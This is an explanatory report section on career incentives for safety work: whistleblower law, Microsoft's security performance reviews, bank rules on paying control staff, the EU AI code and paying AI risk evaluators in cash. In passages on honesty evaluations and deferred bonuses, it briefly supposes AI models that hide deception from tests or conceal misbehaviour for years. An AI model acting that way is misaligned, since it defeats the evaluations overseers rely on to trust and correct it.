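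Large developers must also provide a way to report such dangers anonymously and give the person who reports them monthly updates. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons, so it would have to be specific about those reasons.

It is unclear whether the act would help the three researchers. Its list of protected recipients does not include METR or Redwood Research, where Greenblatt worked. Balesni discussed his proposal with a senior executive, who might count as having authority over him. But a proposal that the whole industry avoid certain designs may not count as a report of a specific danger. Korbak's complaint that METR needed more access may not either.

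Other laws protect different disclosures. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of suspected violations of state or federal law, but much risky AI development is legal. Federal securities law protects reports of suspected securities violations. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, and US Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that such agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators.

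None of these laws addresses the most common career penalty for work that is hard to observe. If a security engineer gets a middling rating because the manager never noticed a good year's work, the rating may be unfair but is legal, because the engineer hasn't reported anything and the manager hasn't retaliated.

Even a rating given as punishment would be hard to challenge. Suppose a safety researcher warns against a launch and is rated "Excellent" instead of "Outstanding" at the next review. In the earlier example based on Meta's bonuses, the lower rating costs the researcher $17,000. The researcher would first have to show that the warning met the legal test, and many sensible warnings wouldn't meet it. In other retaliation cases, California courts generally ask whether the treatment materially affected the terms of employment. A lower bonus might qualify, but a lukewarm comment or a dull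 assignment probably wouldn't.

The researcher would then have to show that the warning affected the rating. When good safety work is hard to tell from bad, a manager can always cite doubts about its quality, and those doubts may be sincere. SB 53 lets a court award legal fees to an employee who wins, but few people would sue over $17,000 when the company they are suing will decide their next rating.

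## Microsoft's use of security in performance reviews and executive pay

Whistleblower laws do not require companies to reward preventive work, but a company can do so through its own rules. In 2024, Microsoft publicly made computer security part of every employee's performance review and of its senior executives' bonuses, after a government inquiry and a former employee had each described the company as neglecting security.

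### An avoidable attack and a rejected warning

In May and June 2023, hackers got into the Microsoft email accounts of more than 500 people, including senior US officials, at 22 organizations. GeekWire identifies the suspected attackers as the Chinese group Storm-0558. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board examined the attack in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate, according to the executive summary quoted in Schneier's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024). It also found that Microsoft's practices had "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management", Claims Journal (2024) reported.

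These findings are about the company as a whole, and a company can underinvest in security while still rating its security staff fairly. The case of Andrew Harris, who investigated attacks on Microsoft's customers, shows more of what an individual employee faced. In 2016, while looking into a breach at a large company, he found a flaw in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling who can sign in to what. ProPublica reported in 2024 that he repeatedly tried to get Microsoft to fix it and that the company rebuffed him every time.

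Harris says a product leader told him that admitting the flaw would shake customers' confidence while Microsoft was preparing a major bid for the government's cloud computing business. According to CPO Magazine, the product leader also told him that a long-term workaround was on its way. Harris warned some of the most sensitive customers himself and oversaw the repair for the New York Police Department. He left Microsoft in August 2020. Within months, US officials confirmed the SolarWinds attack. ProPublica found that Russian hackers had used the flaw in that attack to take data from several federal agencies, including the one that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

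Harris had therefore already left when he was proved right, so no performance review could reward him for it. At Microsoft's present rate of two or three reviews a year, an employee who gave a warning at the end of 2016 would have had at least seven reviews by August 2020.

Microsoft played down its responsibility for the SolarWinds attack, according to ProPublica. In June 2024, the company's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue in the government's report (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). But that report was about the 2023 attack, so his statement doesn't confirm Harris's account of events between 2016 and 2020.

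### The new rules

On 3 May 2024, chief executive Satya Nadella told all employees in a memo that if they had to choose between security and another priority, they should "do security", even if that meant releasing features later or giving less support to old systems. The same month, Microsoft said that part of senior executives' pay would depend on progress in security and that it would place a deputy chief information security officer in each product group.

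Kathleen Hogan, the chief people officer, then announced the change to performance reviews in a memo on 5 August. Every employee now sets a "Security Core Priority", which has a part common to all employees and an optional part specific to their role. Employees discuss their progress and impact with their manager in their regular review, which Microsoft calls a Connect.

| | Employees | Chief executive |
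|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The employee's manager | The board |
| On what evidence | The employee's goals and a conversation about progress and impact | The board's own assessment, which for fiscal 2025 cited new security initiatives |
| Pay at stake | Bonuses, pay rises and promotion, with no stated share | Part of the 30% of the cash bonus that depends on operational results |

Microsoft told staff that security work would be a "key input" when managers recommend rewards, according to The Verge Today's *Microsoft security performance reviews employees top priority*. Verdict went further, reporting that employees who weren't proactive about security would have worse chances of promotion and pay rises. But Microsoft did not say how much security could affect anyone's pay, so employees could not work out what a month of security work was worth to them. By contrast, a week before Hogan's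 memo, it had announced a one-time cash award worth 10% to 25% of each employee's annual bonus.

Hogan's memo calls security the company's number-one priority. The performance review, however, lists it alongside two older core priorities, one on diversity and inclusion and one for managers.

### How much the chief executive could lose

Security first counted towards executive bonuses in fiscal 2025, which ended in June 2025. Financial results determined 70% of Nadella's cash bonus, and operational results determined the other 30%, according to Fintool, a data site for investors. The board scored the financial results at 117% of target and the operational results at 151.67%, which gives:

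*0.70 × 117% + 0.30 × 151.67% = 127.4%*

Nadella's target was $7.5 million, so he received $9.56 million.

Operational results cover security, culture, and a category for product, customers and stakeholders. If the three count equally, security determines 10% of the bonus, or $750,000 at target. That would be about 0.8% of Nadella's total pay of $96.4 million that year. Even if security had determined the entire operational score, it would have accounted for $3.4 million, or 3.5% of his pay.

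In its October 2026 proxy statement, which asks shareholders to approve executives' pay, Microsoft put Satya Nadella's pay for fiscal 2026 at $90.6 million, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*. Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* reports that this includes $77.5 million in stock and a $10.3 million cash bonus.

A 1% fall in the value of that stock would cost Nadella $775,000, slightly more than the security part of his target bonus if all parts were weighted equally. A serious breach could easily cost him more through the share price than through his bonus. But stock made up most of his pay in fiscal 2024, before the bonus rule existed, so he already had this incentive while the company was neglecting security.

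The bonus rule may have more effect by making the board discuss security every year than through the money. It also affects the people who decide whether to delay a product, and Harris's account suggests that his warning failed with them.

### One engineer's review

Suppose an engineer who works on the software customers use to sign in sets a security priority in July, with an optional part about finding and fixing weaknesses in that software. By the next summer, the engineer has done five pieces of security work.

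| Work | What the engineer can show | What the manager still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a security course | A completion record | Whether the engineer now works differently |
| Removes 200 unused accounts | The number of accounts before and after | Whether an attacker would have used any of them |
| Repairs a flaw and delays a feature by three weeks | A test attack that used to work and now fails | How soon anyone else would have found the flaw |
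| Searches the rest of the code and finds nothing | A list of the files and the tests | How carefully the engineer looked |
| Warns that a design is unsafe, but the product leader disagrees | A dated memo | Who was right, perhaps for years |

The first three are much easier to reward than before, because the review now has a place for them and the engineer has something to write there. The fourth has the same problem as any quiet year, and the fifth is the situation Harris was in.

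The repair could still lower the engineer's pay. Suppose the annual bonus is normally $40,000 and security counts for 10% of it. If the repair raises the security part by half but the delay lowers the rest by a fifth, the engineer gains $2,000 and loses $7,200. Security would have to count for about 29% of the bonus for the engineer to break even.

Nadella's instruction could therefore matter more than the weight reviews give to security. If the manager follows it and ignores the delay, the engineer keeps the $7,200, and even a small weight on security makes the repair worthwhile. The engineer can also quote the instruction if the manager complains.

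It would have helped Harris less, because a product leader who doesn't want to fix a flaw can say that it isn't serious and so doesn't put security in conflict with anything else. A deputy security officer in the product group could judge who is right about the flaw better than most managers could, if the engineer can reach one and the product leader has to listen.

### Results up to 2026

Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) covers the Secure Future Initiative, the wider security programme that includes the review priority. The company had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its most urgent security tasks and opened an academy to teach employees about security. These steps show a large effort, but not how much safer the products became. The report came out only weeks after the change to reviews, so few employees could have received rewards under the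 new rules by then.

The size of Microsoft's security effort makes it hard to isolate the effect of reviews and bonuses. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, 34,000 of them cost $6.8 billion a year. Security would probably have improved with that much labour even if nobody's review had changed.

Executive payouts aren't good evidence of success either. The operational score of 151.67% covered security and other matters, and the board also cited Nadella's work on AI infrastructure and the adoption of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. His cash bonus rose by more than $4 million in fiscal 2025, but the previous year's bonus was low because he had asked for a reduction, as GeekWire notes.

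In fiscal 2026, a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue reduced his bonus, Constantin reports, though the bonus was still larger than the year before. The board could take the Xbox figure from the company's accounts, but it has to judge for itself how secure the company is.

Serious breaches are too rare to provide a good test of the new rules, even though counting them seems more objective. Suppose Microsoft would average one serious breach a year without the rules. Over two years, it would have a 14% chance of no serious breach even if the rules did nothing, and a 63% chance of at least one even if they halved the rate. Even researchers who knew the old rate exactly would need about 20 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

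The count can also move for reasons that have nothing to do with how well staff do their jobs:

- Old flaws can stay hidden for years. Harris found his in 2016, and the attack that used it came to light in 2020. A breach in 2026 might say more about code from 2020 than about the latest reviews.
- Better security teams notice more. Staff who look harder may discover intrusions that the company would once have missed, and the count then rises.
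- Attackers adapt. A foreign government that badly wants Microsoft's data may try harder as the defences improve, or choose an easier target.

A comparison between teams would be more useful. Each year, Microsoft could have testers attack a random sample of its products without warning the teams, and record how often the testers got in and how quickly each team fixed the flaws. If products improved most where managers gave security the most weight in reviews, that would be decent evidence that the reviews helped. But managers who care about security may run better teams anyway, so assigning the weight at random would give stronger evidence.

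In October 2026, Microsoft offered buyouts to about 60,000 employees but excluded those in security, marketing and commercial business, Rediff reports. This suggests that Microsoft wanted to keep its security staff, although it also denied them the chance to leave with a payment. The exclusion is weak evidence that security had gained special standing, because marketing and commercial staff were excluded too.

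In November, Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, announced bigger stock awards for its top performers and formal talks with employees who fall below expectations. The head of the division wrote that meeting the current standard meant showing a "meaningful step-change in impact", according to Business Today's *Bigger rewards, tougher reviews*. What managers count as impact matters more when pay differences are larger. The new awards could help people who make security repairs if managers count that work, but the multitasking problem will get worse if managers mostly notice new features.

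### When everyone has a security goal

Hogan told employees that the security priority was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise", but it could become one. Many employees, such as those who plan events or check invoices, have little to do with security beyond taking a course and reporting suspicious emails. Their managers may know no more about security than they do. The part that could reveal real differences between employees is optional, and leaving it blank is easiest.

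Suppose 98% of employees who take security seriously write a satisfactory entry in their review, as do 90% of those who don't. If a manager initially thinks an employee is equally likely to be in either group, a satisfactory entry raises the chance that the employee takes security seriously from 50% to only 52%. Suppose instead that a specialist examines the work itself and passes 90% of the first group but only 30% of the second. A pass raises the chance to 75%.

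A specialist can't examine everyone's work so closely. Microsoft could ask most employees for a short declaration and save closer checks for those who write code, control access or approve launches. Its managers would then have a useful assessment of the people who can do the most damage. But other employees might conclude that security isn't their job, which is the attitude Microsoft was trying to change.

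Now that every employee has a security duty, product engineers need something to report about security, so they have a reason to welcome a specialist's help and acknowledge it in their feedback. But they may also list the specialist's repair as their own achievement. When several people claim the same repair, a manager who wasn't there will have trouble telling who found the flaw.

### What an AI developer could copy

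Microsoft's rule covers all its employees, including those who build AI, but it is about protecting customers and the company from cyber threats, so it doesn't reward an engineer for making a model more honest. A frontier developer wanting to reward safety work more broadly could copy some parts of the scheme more easily than others.

Including safety in every performance review would help the kind of volunteer who, in the 2019 interviews, couldn't fit responsible AI work into a self-assessment. Tying executives' bonuses to safety would give an incentive to the people who decide on launches, whom safety staff often have to persuade. Neither policy requires a perfect measure of safety. For instance, a board can check whether the company met its published safety commitments or whether executives answered written warnings before a launch.

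The scheme fits some safety jobs nearly as well as it fits security. Staff who protect a model's weights can show that a known attack no longer works, and staff who maintain a filter can show how quickly they closed a gap. Another engineer can repeat either test and should get the same answer.

Much safety research has no such test, since a model that scores well for honesty may only have become better at hiding its deception. A bonus tied to the score would reward the researcher either way. Unlike a successful attack on a company's systems, a model's successful deception leaves no evidence of where the team went wrong.

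AI developers could copy Nadella's instruction more easily than the rest of Microsoft's approach, but it would perhaps be the hardest part to apply. Somebody can raise a plausible safety objection to almost any launch of a powerful model. If "do safety" meant that every objection stopped a launch, the company would release almost nothing, and staff would soon learn to ignore the rule. The company would need a person or committee to decide which objections are serious enough to stop a launch. They would often have to decide without a test that could settle the matter, as Microsoft did when Harris and the product leader disagreed.

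## Pay rules for control staff in banks and in the EU's code for AI developers

People who decide which safety objections should stop a launch will find it hard to judge them fairly if a delay would cut their own pay. Banks have long had this problem with control staff, the employees in risk, compliance and audit who check the business and can object to its decisions. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wrote rules on how banks should pay these staff. The EU has since given AI developers a much looser version of those rules.

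### Control staff after the 2008 crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, most banks treated pay and risk as separate subjects. Senior managers negotiated bonuses with the heads of business units, and risk was rarely a main influence on the outcome, according to the *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009) from the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities. Banks paid generous bonuses for high short-term profits even when they were taking on risks that would take years to show. The Forum describes pay as one of many causes of the crisis.

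For example, a trade might earn a bank $20 million this year but have a 10% chance of losing $300 million later, for an average loss of $10 million. A risk officer whose bonus is 0.1% of the trading desk's profit for the year would lose $20,000 by blocking the trade, while one on a fixed salary would lose nothing. The bank could also hold back the bonus and deduct 0.1% of any later loss, so approving the trade would cost the officer $10,000 on average. But the bank would struggle to collect $300,000 from someone who had left by then.

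The Forum wants control staff to have independence and authority. Their pay shouldn't depend on the business areas they oversee, and front-line staff should have no influence over it. It should also be "commensurate with their key role in the firm", because low pay could leave a bank with weaker control staff and undermine their authority. *Title VII Prudential Supervision* of the EU's banking directive similarly requires banks to pay control staff for achieving the aims of their own function. EU regulators also expect most of that pay to be fixed.

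These rules deal with conflicts of interest better than with work that is hard to observe. A bank that pays compliance staff for meeting their function's aims still has to measure how well they meet them, and if it counted the objections they raised, they would raise too many. Fixed pay limits the damage from a bad measure, which is why Holmstrom and Milgrom favoured flat pay for jobs with important unmeasured tasks. But fixed pay gives an excellent compliance officer no more than an adequate one, unless the bank can tell them apart when it decides on promotions.

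The rule on front-line influence would stop an AI developer's launch team from commenting in the performance review of the evaluator who tested its model. This would keep the team from using comments to punish a delay, but it would also exclude the people who may know best whether the tests were careful. One compromise would be to let the team supply facts, such as which flaws the evaluator reported and when, and leave the rating to managers with no part in the launch.

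The Forum doubted that banks would change their pay on their own. Because banks compete for the same people, the Forum expected any bank that acted alone to drift back to normal industry practice. It therefore wanted national supervisors to enforce the principles everywhere. The Forum's successor, the Financial Stability Board, applies them to all significant financial institutions in its summary, *Compensation Practices*.

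### Chief risk officers and bank losses

Evidence on whether powerful control staff make banks safer comes mainly from the top of the hierarchy. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied bank holding companies, which own banks and other financial businesses, in the United States. They started with the 100 largest and kept the 74 that traded on a stock exchange, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. From company filings, they built a yearly index of the strength of each company's risk management between 1999 and 2007. It combines several facts:

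- whether the company has a chief risk officer
- whether that officer is among its five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's
- whether the directors on the board's risk committee have banking experience
- how often the committee meets

Companies with a high index in 2006 had less exposure to risky mortgage securities and a smaller share of bad loans during the next two years, when the crisis hit. Their share prices did only slightly better. Ellul and Yerramilli also followed the companies from 2000 to 2008 and tested whether a company became less risky after its own index rose.

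| Type of risk | How they measured it | Change when the index rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Downside risk | Volatility implied by the price of options that protect against a fall in the company's shares | 0.43 standard deviations lower |
| Tail risk | The shares' average loss on the worst 5% of days for the whole stock market | 0.62 standard deviations lower |
| Aggregate risk | How much the shares' weekly returns varied, compared with the market's | 0.60 standard deviations lower |

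These are large effects. If tail risk follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.62 standard deviations would take a company from the middle of the sample to about the 27th percentile. The published version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) covers 1995 to 2010 and also reports that companies with a higher index had lower tail risk and a higher return on assets.

It is harder to show that strong risk management caused the lower risk. Comparing each company with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as a cautious tradition, but not of changes within a company. For example, a cautious new chief executive might promote the risk officer and sell the risky mortgages in the same year. The index would then rise as risk fell, even if the promotion did nothing to reduce risk. Higher risk could also lead companies to strengthen their controls, which would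 hide some of the benefit of strong risk management.

Ellul and Yerramilli discuss both possibilities. They also predicted each company's index from its own history at least three years earlier, and the result held. This makes reverse causation less likely, but a gradual change in a company's culture could still explain some of the result.

The index also provides little evidence on whether control staff should have fixed pay. A risk officer among the five highest-paid executives of a large American bank probably received a lot of shares, and would score higher than one with a modest fixed salary. The study therefore supports the Forum's view that pay should match the importance of the role, but it doesn't test the rule that pay should be independent of the business. Because the index combines pay with the committee's experience and meetings, it can't show how much the pay mattered.

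Ellul and Yerramilli cite a study by Keys and colleagues that comes closer to isolating the effect of pay. It found that mortgage lenders had lower default rates when the risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' total pay. But a company may pay its risk manager well because it already listens to that person, so raising the risk manager's pay at other companies might achieve little.

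Later research casts doubt on one part of the formula, the board risk committee. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, found that setting one up doesn't reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can be valuable without lowering risk, and point out that many large and complex banks had one before the law required it. In contrast, *Risk governance*, another study of American bank holding companies, found that "risk appetite" practices, in which the board sets out how much risk it will accept, were strongly associated with both performance and tail risk.

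These findings are compatible, since a board can create a committee without giving it anything to enforce. An AI developer that appoints a chief risk officer to satisfy a regulator might similarly gain little. None of these studies covers the careers of ordinary compliance officers and auditors, whose position is closer to that of most safety staff.

### The EU code's provisions on staff

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code prepared by independent experts. Its safety chapter deals with "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks from these models.

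The code borrows the banks' separation of roles. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors how the company manages those risks, and can't also be in charge of research or products. Smaller companies have lighter requirements. Signatories must also give the people responsible for risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. In 2024, Jan Leike said OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of computing power. A team in that position could cite this provision, although the code sets no minimum.

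Signatories also commit to promoting "a healthy risk culture". The code lists seven examples of indicators of such a culture, and three bear directly on careers:

- **Incentives and independence:** The company discourages excessive risk-taking by "setting incentives and affording sufficient independence of staff" who assess and reduce risks.
- **Surveys:** Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so.
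- **Non-retaliation:** The company doesn't punish people for giving the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The code's examples of punishment include "negative evaluations" as well as dismissal and demotion, so they cover retaliation through performance reviews. But the indicator containing these examples concerns information for the authorities. An engineer who objects in a launch meeting has to rely on a vaguer indicator, that the company allows staff to challenge decisions about risk. Proving that a low rating was a punishment would also be as hard as it is under whistleblower law.

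These indicators are only examples, so a company could argue that it promotes a healthy culture in other ways. The code doesn't say who should set an evaluator's bonus or how much of the evaluator's pay should be fixed. A bank supervisor can cite a specific rule when asking whether a trading desk influenced a compliance officer's bonus, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, would have to rely on a general phrase about incentives.

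The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 28 signatories in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta wasn't on the list. The Commission describes that chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so most of the 28 have little to do under it.

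Companies that don't sign the code still have to obey the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the act, so the Commission can't fine a company just for departing from the code. A signatory that ignored the code's provisions on risk culture would lose an easy way to show compliance and have to persuade the Commission by other means. No public case appears to concern how a developer pays or rates its safety staff.

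The code could still make some safety work easier to verify. Signatories keep track of their main decisions about risk and hand over the details if the AI Office asks. They also send the office a report on each model that the safety chapter covers, normally without redactions. Information relevant to the report includes whether people can still follow the model's chain of thought, the problem Tomek Korbak studied at OpenAI. A researcher's warning about this could therefore reach a regulator with the power to act on it. That might strengthen the researcher's position inside the company, but other employers wouldn't see the full report.

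### How safety frameworks score on risk culture

Safety frameworks are documents in which frontier developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight developers with the EU code. It lists frameworks for five of them but not for the other three, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher gave each criterion a first score of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, and two others checked that the scores were consistent across companies. A score of 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the practice, and 50% means that it gives a fair amount of detail but leaves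 important gaps. The culture score is the average of three criteria:

| Company | Leaders' commitment to managing risk | Training, drills and similar habits | Channels and protection for speaking up | Culture score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
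| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Anthropic received its 90% for promising anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and no contracts that could discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns. OpenAI's framework includes a whistleblower policy but, according to Stelling and colleagues, no commitment against retaliation.

These scores are based on documents, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may be better or worse. xAI got 50% for risk culture partly because it said it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Yet it released Grok 4 without a model card, the report on a model's testing that its framework had led people to expect. Google DeepMind's 0% for speaking up doesn't show that its staff are afraid to do so. Microsoft makes security part of every performance review, but it gets credit for this only if its framework mentions it. Anthropic has replaced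 its framework since the assessment.

The assessment measures documents, and it also gives little weight to culture. Culture makes up 10% of the governance score, and governance makes up a quarter of the total. If OpenAI matched Anthropic on culture, its overall score would rise only from 33% to about 34%.

None of the 65 criteria covers the pay or promotion of safety staff, so a company could get full marks for culture while paying its evaluators a bonus for every launch. The closest criterion is whether the company has an executive who makes sure that it manages risk properly but doesn't own the risks. Eight of the 12 companies score zero on it. Anthropic scores 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but this officer also approves some decisions to train or release models, so it is unclear whether the role is to check those decisions or to make them.

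### Cash or shares for risk evaluators

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposes a more specific rule than any in the code. Nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who judge whether a new model is safe to release, receive much of their pay in shares. The shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so an evaluator who warns that a model is unsafe risks losing a lot of money. Paying evaluators in cash would remove this conflict of interest.

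One commenter on the post estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at large AI companies earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. An evaluator who earns $300,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares each year would hold $1.2 million in shares after two years. If the evaluator then found a flaw that would take a long time to fix, and a delay would halve the share price, the delay would cost the evaluator $600,000, or two years' cash salary. If recommending a delay raised its chance from 20% to 70%, the recommendation would cost the evaluator $300,000 on average, while an evaluator paid only in cash would lose nothing.

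Shares also give an evaluator a reason to prevent accidents. Suppose the flaw could cause an accident that would make the shares worthless, and that a delay would prevent it. An evaluator who cared only about money would recommend the delay if the chance of an accident was greater than the percentage by which the delay would lower the share price. That threshold is an alarmingly high 50% in the first example, but it would be 2% if the delay lowered the price by 2%. Most delays are short, so the conflict is usually much milder than in that example. It is worst for the most serious flaws, which take longest to fix, and for accidents that would hurt the public much more than the company.

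The Forum's principles allow control staff to be paid in shares, and let the mix of cash and equity vary with a person's role if the firm can explain it. An AI developer would find it hard to explain why the people who judge its launches should receive two-thirds of their pay in shares. Fahlenbrach and Stulz, cited by Ellul and Yerramilli, found that banks whose chief executives' incentives were better aligned with shareholders' interests did worse in the crisis. This weakens one argument the developer might make for paying these staff in shares, that shareholders have the most to lose from a disaster.

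The same commenter calculated that replacing shares with cash would cost an extra $600 million a year for 1,000 employees. Another replied that only a small fraction of them evaluate risk. For 50 evaluators, the extra cost would be $30 million a year, which a leading developer could afford. The company would then have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities obviously does, but the executive who reads the results and approves the launch may have far more influence and far more shares.

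Recruitment is a bigger problem. If the company's shares triple in value, a $600,000 grant becomes worth $1.8 million, and an evaluator who took the same amount in cash ends up $1.2 million behind a colleague who trains models. If the shares lose two-thirds of their value, the evaluator ends up $400,000 ahead. People who join a fast-growing company tend to expect its shares to rise, so they may see a cash-only job as a pay cut. The rule could create a penalty for safety work, on top of any penalty for results that are hard to see. Researchers would also be less willing to move into evaluation if they had to give up future share grants. A company that adopted the rule alone might lose evaluators to rivals, as the Forum expected would happen to banks.

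Cash could also weaken long-term loyalty. One commenter worried that people paid entirely up front would no longer have a financial stake in the future they are supposed to protect. Another suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI safely brought the world enormous benefits, though somebody would have to decide, perhaps decades later, whether that had happened.

Deferred cash seems more practical. A company could hold back part of an evaluator's bonus for two years and then ask outside experts to compare the evaluation with how the model behaved. The evaluator would have a reason to be accurate and to stay, and the bonus would not depend on the share price. But if the model hid its misbehaviour for the whole two years, the company would pay the bonus for an evaluation that missed it.

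The strongest objection, according to the post, is that a warning is more convincing from someone who stands to lose $600,000 by giving it than from someone with nothing at stake. Shares may therefore make warnings more persuasive, but they also discourage people from giving them. The post replies that a company shouldn't judge a risk by how much the evaluator has sacrificed to report it, and even the person who raised the objection favours cash.

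If a developer switched to paying evaluators in cash, a launch team could still punish an evaluator with complaints that lower the evaluator's rating and bonus. The developer would therefore still need the banks' rule that front-line staff may not influence the pay of control staff.
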